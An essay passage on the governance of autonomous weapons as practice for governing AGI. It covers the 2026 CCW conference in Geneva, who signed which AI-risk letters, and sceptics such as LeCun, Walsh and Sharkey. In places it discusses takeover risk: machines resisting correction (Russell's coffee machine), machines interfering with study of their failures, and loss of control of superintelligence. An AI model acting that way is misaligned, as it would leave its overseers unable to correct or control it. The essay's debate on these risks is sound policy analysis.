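Aguirre's other reason for caring about autonomous weapons had less to do with the weapons. He called governing them a "dry-run" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He saw these parallels:

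- competitors are naturally drawn into a race, and the race is dangerous;
- armed forces are bound to be involved with autonomous weapons and may be involved with AGI;
- national governments are bound to be involved with the weapons and are likely to be involved with AGI;
- developers will probably keep secrets, and some information will be dangerous to share;
- it is hard to say who is morally responsible for what the system does;
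- people may be unable to predict or control the system;
- early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

The last parallel is a good one. Human Rights Watch worried about a robot that mistakes a toy gun for a real one, while Russell worried about a swarm of weapons that makes no mistakes. A chatbot can likewise do harm by giving bad medical advice or by giving excellent advice to a terrorist. The parallel about control is looser, because "control" means different things in the two debates.

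Aguirre thought the institutions needed to govern AGI would not appear from nowhere. Bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that has drawn up principles for AI, tend to leave out military matters because this makes agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part, persuading rival powers to accept limits that affect their security.

He also thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start. The public disliked them, and few companies were making money from the kinds a treaty might ban. When FLI polled AI researchers on a list of principles for the field, the one about avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons got more support than any other.

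### What his readers doubted

The reader who questioned the escalation argument agreed that autonomous weapons could be useful practice, but thought a ban would waste the opportunity. This reader argued that the aim with AGI was to develop it safely, and that armies that never built autonomous weapons would learn nothing about building them safely. Aguirre replied that the valuable practice was for rival governments to decide together what people may delegate to machines and then enforce the decision. In any case, hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones.

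This objection was stronger in 2020, at least against FLI, which was not then asking anyone to stop developing AGI. Since 2025 FLI has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and a weapons ban is much better practice for that than for writing safety standards. People who want powerful AI developed carefully but without a halt can still make the objection.

The same reader also disputed Aguirre's claim that weapons were the easiest case. The reader expected defence companies and arguments about national security to become powerful obstacles, and thought agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier to reach. Autonomous weapons might look like an easy subject for military powers in 2020, the reader argued, but this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Aguirre doubted that the civilian subjects were easier, since few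 politicians cared about them. Even if they were easier, he wrote, an agreement on something that armies didn't care about would prove little.

The war in Ukraine, which has made armies want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, has borne out the reader's prediction.

Another reader doubted that a treaty about warfare would be the right tool for AGI. They put the chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services at more than 30%. Aguirre conceded that in that case work on weapons would set less of a precedent and bodies such as the OECD would matter more, but he thought it made sense to prepare for several possibilities. So far, companies selling services have built the most prominent general-purpose systems, the situation in which he expected his argument to be weakest.

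The most basic complaint was that nobody had written a good law. Two readers thought a rule requiring a "human in the loop" would achieve little, because someone could sit in an office clicking "confirm" without understanding what the system was doing. One of them compared defining autonomous weapons to banning fake news from social media feeds, which sounds simple but is hard to write into a rule. He thought campaigners should produce a workable proposal before campaigning. A pointless and expensive rule would also make AI companies hostile to regulators, making it harder to pass the rules that matter most.

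Aguirre answered that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons with or without a treaty, and that some sensible policies are possible only if rivals adopt them too. He did not think goodwill was limited, because one agreement can make the next easier. He suggested banning the weapons that were easiest to abuse and least useful to major powers, such as the drones in *Slaughterbots*, and agreeing on rules for the rest, covering tracking, proliferation and human control. He wrote that, in FLI's experience, good ideas emerged once experts met to look for them.

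He also thought that arms control treaties were a fairer comparison than domestic regulation, which had a mixed record. He cited the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, among others, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. A critic replied that the treaty was so ambiguous about property that it now hindered industry in space. When a colleague of Aguirre's blamed governments for not updating it, the critic said that anyone who proposes a treaty should expect this, because changing a treaty is much harder than leaving it alone.

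This last point is more serious for general-purpose AI than for drones. A ban on small explosive drones could stay the same for decades, but a limit on the computation used for training would have to fall every few years as training became more efficient. If every member had to agree to each change, the treaty might be out of date soon after it came into force.

### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's review conference tested whether states could take even the first step. In October seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's committees then suggested a slower timetable, ending in 2028. 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution that showed broad support for international controls,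 according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), from Magnus Løvold's newsletter, gives an unusually detailed account of the conference, though the newsletter comes from Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority supported negotiations, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on.

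At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

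According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was also positive, ABC News reported, though she acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty.

Tegmark blamed the consensus rule for what he called "an empty agreement". The rule does make failure likely. The convention has 128 parties, and if each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance of all accepting it would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%. States don't decide independently, but the calculation shows why one failure under this rule is weak evidence of what most governments want.

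A majority vote would have started the negotiations but could not have made Russia or the United States sign the result. Campaigners against landmines faced the same problem in the 1990s. The treaty they won in 1997 came from talks outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate outside the CCW too. A treaty without the major powers could still do some good, since its members could stop their own arms companies from making the weapons or selling them to warlords.

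If Tegmark is right that everybody loses when anybody loses control of a superintelligence, a treaty signed by every country except the United States and China would protect no one. But a useful agreement might need very few signatures at first. Trump and Xi do not need the consent of 126 other governments to make a deal, so the CCW's consensus rule is a poor guide to whether they could reach one.

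The behaviour of the United States is a better guide, and it is discouraging. If autonomous weapons were the easiest case, as Aguirre believed, more than a decade of talks without a treaty is a bad sign for anything harder. His critics never thought weapons were the easiest case, so they have reason to find the failure in Geneva less discouraging for AI in general.

The motives also differ. In Geneva, governments were protecting their freedom to build weapons they expect to control, which is the situation in the first payoff table. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have a reason to stop building it, and armies have no such reason to give up drones. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he does not expect to lose control of the technology, or is not convinced enough of that danger to accept global rules.

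Robert Trager, a political scientist who replied to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, expects the major powers to keep their autonomous weapons. He suggests trying to stop the most advanced ones from spreading to other countries, rather than seeking a complete ban. Countries that gave up a means of defence would need security guarantees in return, and he is not sure the plan would work. A similar policy for general-purpose AI might keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It would do nothing to prevent a loss of control in the United States or China, because both would still be free to build superintelligence.

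## Weapons campaigners who doubted the extinction warnings

Yann LeCun signed the weapons letter in 2015, when he ran AI research at Facebook. In March 2023 he denied a rumour that he had signed the pause letter and said he disagreed with its premise. He did not sign the extinction statement either, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported. His positions are consistent, because the case against general-purpose AI needs premises that the case against killer robots does not, and he rejects some of them.

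### Who signed what

Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* and Stop Killer Robots' copy of the 2015 weapons letter list the letter's most prominent signatories. The Center for AI Safety publishes a long list of people who signed the extinction statement. A blog post, careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), preserves about 1,300 early signatures from the pause letter. The table compares these lists, leaving out Russell, Tegmark and Bengio, who signed all three texts.

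| Name | Weapons letter | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of FLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of FLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
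| Peter Norvig, co-author of Russell's textbook | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Daniel Dennett, philosopher | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Barbara Grosz, Harvard | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Henry Kautz, University of Rochester | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Noam Chomsky, linguist | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Stephen Goose, Human Rights Watch | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Toby Walsh | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
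| Yann LeCun | Yes | No | No |
| Bart Selman, Cornell | Not among the leading names | Not listed | Yes |
| Noel Sharkey | Not among the leading names | Not listed | Not listed |

Of the fifteen people covered here who definitely signed the weapons letter, nine also signed at least one of the 2023 texts. They are famous people, not a random sample, so the proportion may be different among all the letter's signatories.

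A name's absence from a list is also much weaker evidence of disagreement than a refusal to sign. The blog post has only about 4% of the signatures that the pause letter eventually collected, and the list for the extinction statement is incomplete too. Even a confirmed refusal may not mean disagreement. Hinton told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job. Musk is missing from the extinction list, but an article in The Conversation in July 2015 counted him, Wozniak and Stephen Hawking among those warning that AI was a danger to mankind. Hawking signed the weapons letter but died in 2018, before the 2023 warnings.

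Some of the differences probably come from what each text asked for. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the extinction statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. Hassabis could sign the statement without agreeing to stop his own company's research. Wozniak signed the more demanding pause letter, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that in 2025 he also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

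Other people accepted the extinction warning without supporting a weapons ban. The signatories listed by the Center for AI Safety include Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has long argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and Torsten Reil, co-chief executive of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-guided attack drones. Reil can without contradiction build weapons he expects to control while worrying about machines beyond anyone's control.

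### LeCun and the goals of machines

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He expects machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, but he thinks, as he did in his argument with Russell in 2019, that engineers can choose the machines' objectives and build in guardrails that the machines could not override.

LeCun compared worrying about superintelligence now to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had built one, but engineers later made jet engines extremely reliable. So he rejects two premises of the extinction argument: that dangerous machines are near, and that people will fail to give them safe goals.

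Later that month, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

Engineers made jet engines reliable by studying the ones that failed. The turbojet comparison is weak here, because Russell's argument about wrongly specified objectives gives a reason to think that a very capable machine might interfere with attempts to study its failures. LeCun can answer that the first such machines will be weak enough to study safely, which is plausible if progress is gradual.

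LeCun's support for open models is harder to reconcile with his guardrails, since users could remove the guardrails. He usually answers that well-behaved AI systems will outnumber and defeat the bad ones. That may be right for spam or cyberattacks, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

LeCun also objected to the remedy. In an online discussion with the AI researcher Andrew Ng in April 2023, he accepted regulating products but opposed regulating research and development. His signature on the weapons letter is consistent with this position, because a killer drone is a product and the letter did not ask anyone to stop studying computer vision.

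LeCun had not softened by November 2025. After Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by its own model, he accused people of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. He then left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start Advanced Machine Intelligence. The company is based on his view that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but that systems that learn how the physical world works might. Language models have since made progress in mathematics, which counts against his low opinion of them, though not against his claim that people can choose machines' goals.

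### Walsh and the remedy

Toby Walsh, who announced the weapons letter with Russell in Buenos Aires, disputed one version of the extinction argument in his 2016 article *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He accepted that machines might reach human-level intelligence, but questioned whether a machine that could improve itself would quickly go far beyond it. One of his reasons was that improvements may bring diminishing returns, because designers find the easy ones first.

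The size of this effect depends on how returns diminish. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine starts with an ability of 100 and redesigns itself 50 times. If each redesign adds 10% to its current ability, it ends with

100 × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 11,700

If a machine starts at 100, the first redesign adds 10, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never add up to more than 20. The machine therefore never gets past 120, however many redesigns it goes through.

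Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so Walsh's argument is a good reason not to treat runaway improvement as inevitable. But people could lose control of AI even without runaway improvement. A machine at 120 might be enough if it could run as a million copies that share what they learn, the advantage that worried Hinton. The ceiling might also be far above the human level, since there is no reason to expect that evolution brought humans to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

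Walsh named his 2018 book *2062* after the year by which the experts he had surveyed typically expected machines to match people. Bengio's 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years would put that at least about two decades earlier. It is not clear how far Walsh had revised the date by 2026.

Walsh's case for a weapons ban, made in The Conversation on the day of the letter, suggests another reason someone might support that ban but not the pause. He did not expect a ban to prevent the development of the technology. A few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon, he wrote, just as medical lasers use the same technology as the blinding lasers that countries banned in the 1990s. But no arms company sells blinding lasers, and there are no victims to care for. Walsh thought stigma and the consequences of a breach would similarly keep autonomous weapons out of conventional armies. Terrorists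 would ignore the ban, but they would have to make the weapons because they could not buy them.

Walsh reasoned that people can use AI, like most technologies, for good or bad, and that governments should prohibit the bad uses. The pause letter asked developers to stop making a technology before anyone had chosen how to use it. Someone who accepted Walsh's reasoning in 2015 could therefore think the pause wrongly targeted the technology instead of its bad uses.

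Supporters of the pause can reply that a ban on bad uses works only while people decide how the technology is used. If a system escapes control, the harm may come from an ordinary use, such as managing a company's suppliers, which leaves no particular use to stigmatise. Only someone who already accepts that loss of control is a serious possibility will find this reply convincing. Walsh's approach is already law for biological weapons, where the harm is misuse, but a treaty against the weapons does not stop someone from using a downloaded model to learn how to make them.

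### Sharkey and machines that are too stupid

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, was warning about armed robots in 2007, six years before Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that became part of the wider campaign. He objected mainly that machines could not reliably tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate to its military value.

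Sharkey opposed the weapons because he had a low opinion of AI. In a 2009 interview with New Scientist, he described AI as impressive engineering and said the intelligence was the programmer's, not the machine's. Asked why people so often predict that robots will take over, he said that technological artefacts have no will or desire, so he saw no reason they would want to take over.

A campaigner who firmly believes that a robot will never recognise a surrendering soldier will find it hard to believe that a later machine will outwit humanity, and so has little reason to sign a statement about extinction. Russell didn't have this difficulty, because he had objected to the weapons on the assumption that they would work.

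In 2009, Sharkey rejected the premise that machines could have goals of their own. Russell's coffee machine is an answer to this, since it resists correction without having any desires. Sharkey could still have doubted that any machine would be able to plan so well. That doubt was reasonable in 2009, but it is much less reasonable about the AI agents of 2026. The interview took place thirteen years before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether he has changed his mind.

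Not everyone who worked on robot arms control doubted the 2023 warnings. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York who founded the committee with Sharkey, is on careersettler's list of people who signed the pause letter. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief when the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began, signed the extinction statement.

### Did superintelligence take attention away from weapons?

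Some researchers complain that the extinction warnings have harmed the campaign against autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, write that these weapons have lately received less attention than superintelligent AI. They think the weapons deserve more, because the danger from them is nearer and "requires fewer assumptions" about how technology will develop. They cite FLI and Bengio for the concern about superintelligent AI, and Russell for the call to ban the weapons.

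Their argument, which differs from Russell's and Sharkey's, is that autonomous weapons could make wars more common. They assume, optimistically, that the weapons will comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. But a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so starting a war does it less political damage. If machines halved the deaths in each war but wars became three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. Better technology makes this worse, because more capable machines let a government risk fewer soldiers. The weapons letter had briefly mentioned this argument in 2015.

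The claim about assumptions is fair. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume that armies will replace soldiers with machines and that governments will be more willing to fight when fewer of their own soldiers will die. As evidence for the first assumption, they could already point to at least 24 models of loitering munition (drones that circle until they find a target) from 16 countries. The extinction argument depends on machines becoming far more capable than people, pursuing goals that people do not share, and successfully resisting correction.

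A danger that depends on fewer assumptions is more likely, but not necessarily more important. If each of the three assumptions about superintelligence had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. That chance of extinction would deserve a great deal of attention even if more frequent wars were certain. Someone who gave each assumption a 1% chance would get one in a million, and would have good reason to agree with the complaint.

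The two causes may also conflict over policy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues advise governments to avoid "futile" restrictions on AI hardware and software, which they do not expect to stop the weapons from spreading. They worry that a backlash against the weapons, or military competition, will lead to censorship and limits on civilian research. Yet controls on chips are central to most plans for stopping superintelligence. If a government adopted them for that purpose, they could still burden researchers without limiting the spread of drones.

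They agree that it would be best if nobody built the weapons, but they think the time for the full ban the campaigners want is passing. They would settle for openness about what the weapons can do and a significant human presence on the battlefield.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) promoted both causes, and its newer open letters fit the complaint. Its page for the pause letter links to four later ones, about licensing AI, existential threats in general, superintelligence and "pro-human" AI. None is mainly about autonomous weapons. The superintelligence statement has about four times as many signatures as the weapons letter, although the weapons letter came out ten years earlier. A few links on a website are weak evidence, however, and FLI may not need another letter about weapons when it already has a famous one.

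FLI's other work suggests the opposite. Tallinn gave a keynote speech at an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, a year after he signed both 2023 texts. He warned about mistakes in recognising targets, the argument Russell had tried to steer the campaign away from. FLI and Tegmark were still campaigning for a weapons treaty in 2026. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, employs Choussat, who wrote the 2026 warning about drones as weapons of mass destruction.

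FLI added a cause without dropping its work on autonomous weapons. It may still have given weapons a smaller share of its money and staff than it otherwise would have, and its budget would be better evidence of that than its letters. But more attention from FLI would probably not have changed the outcome in Geneva, where the United States and Russia stood in the way.
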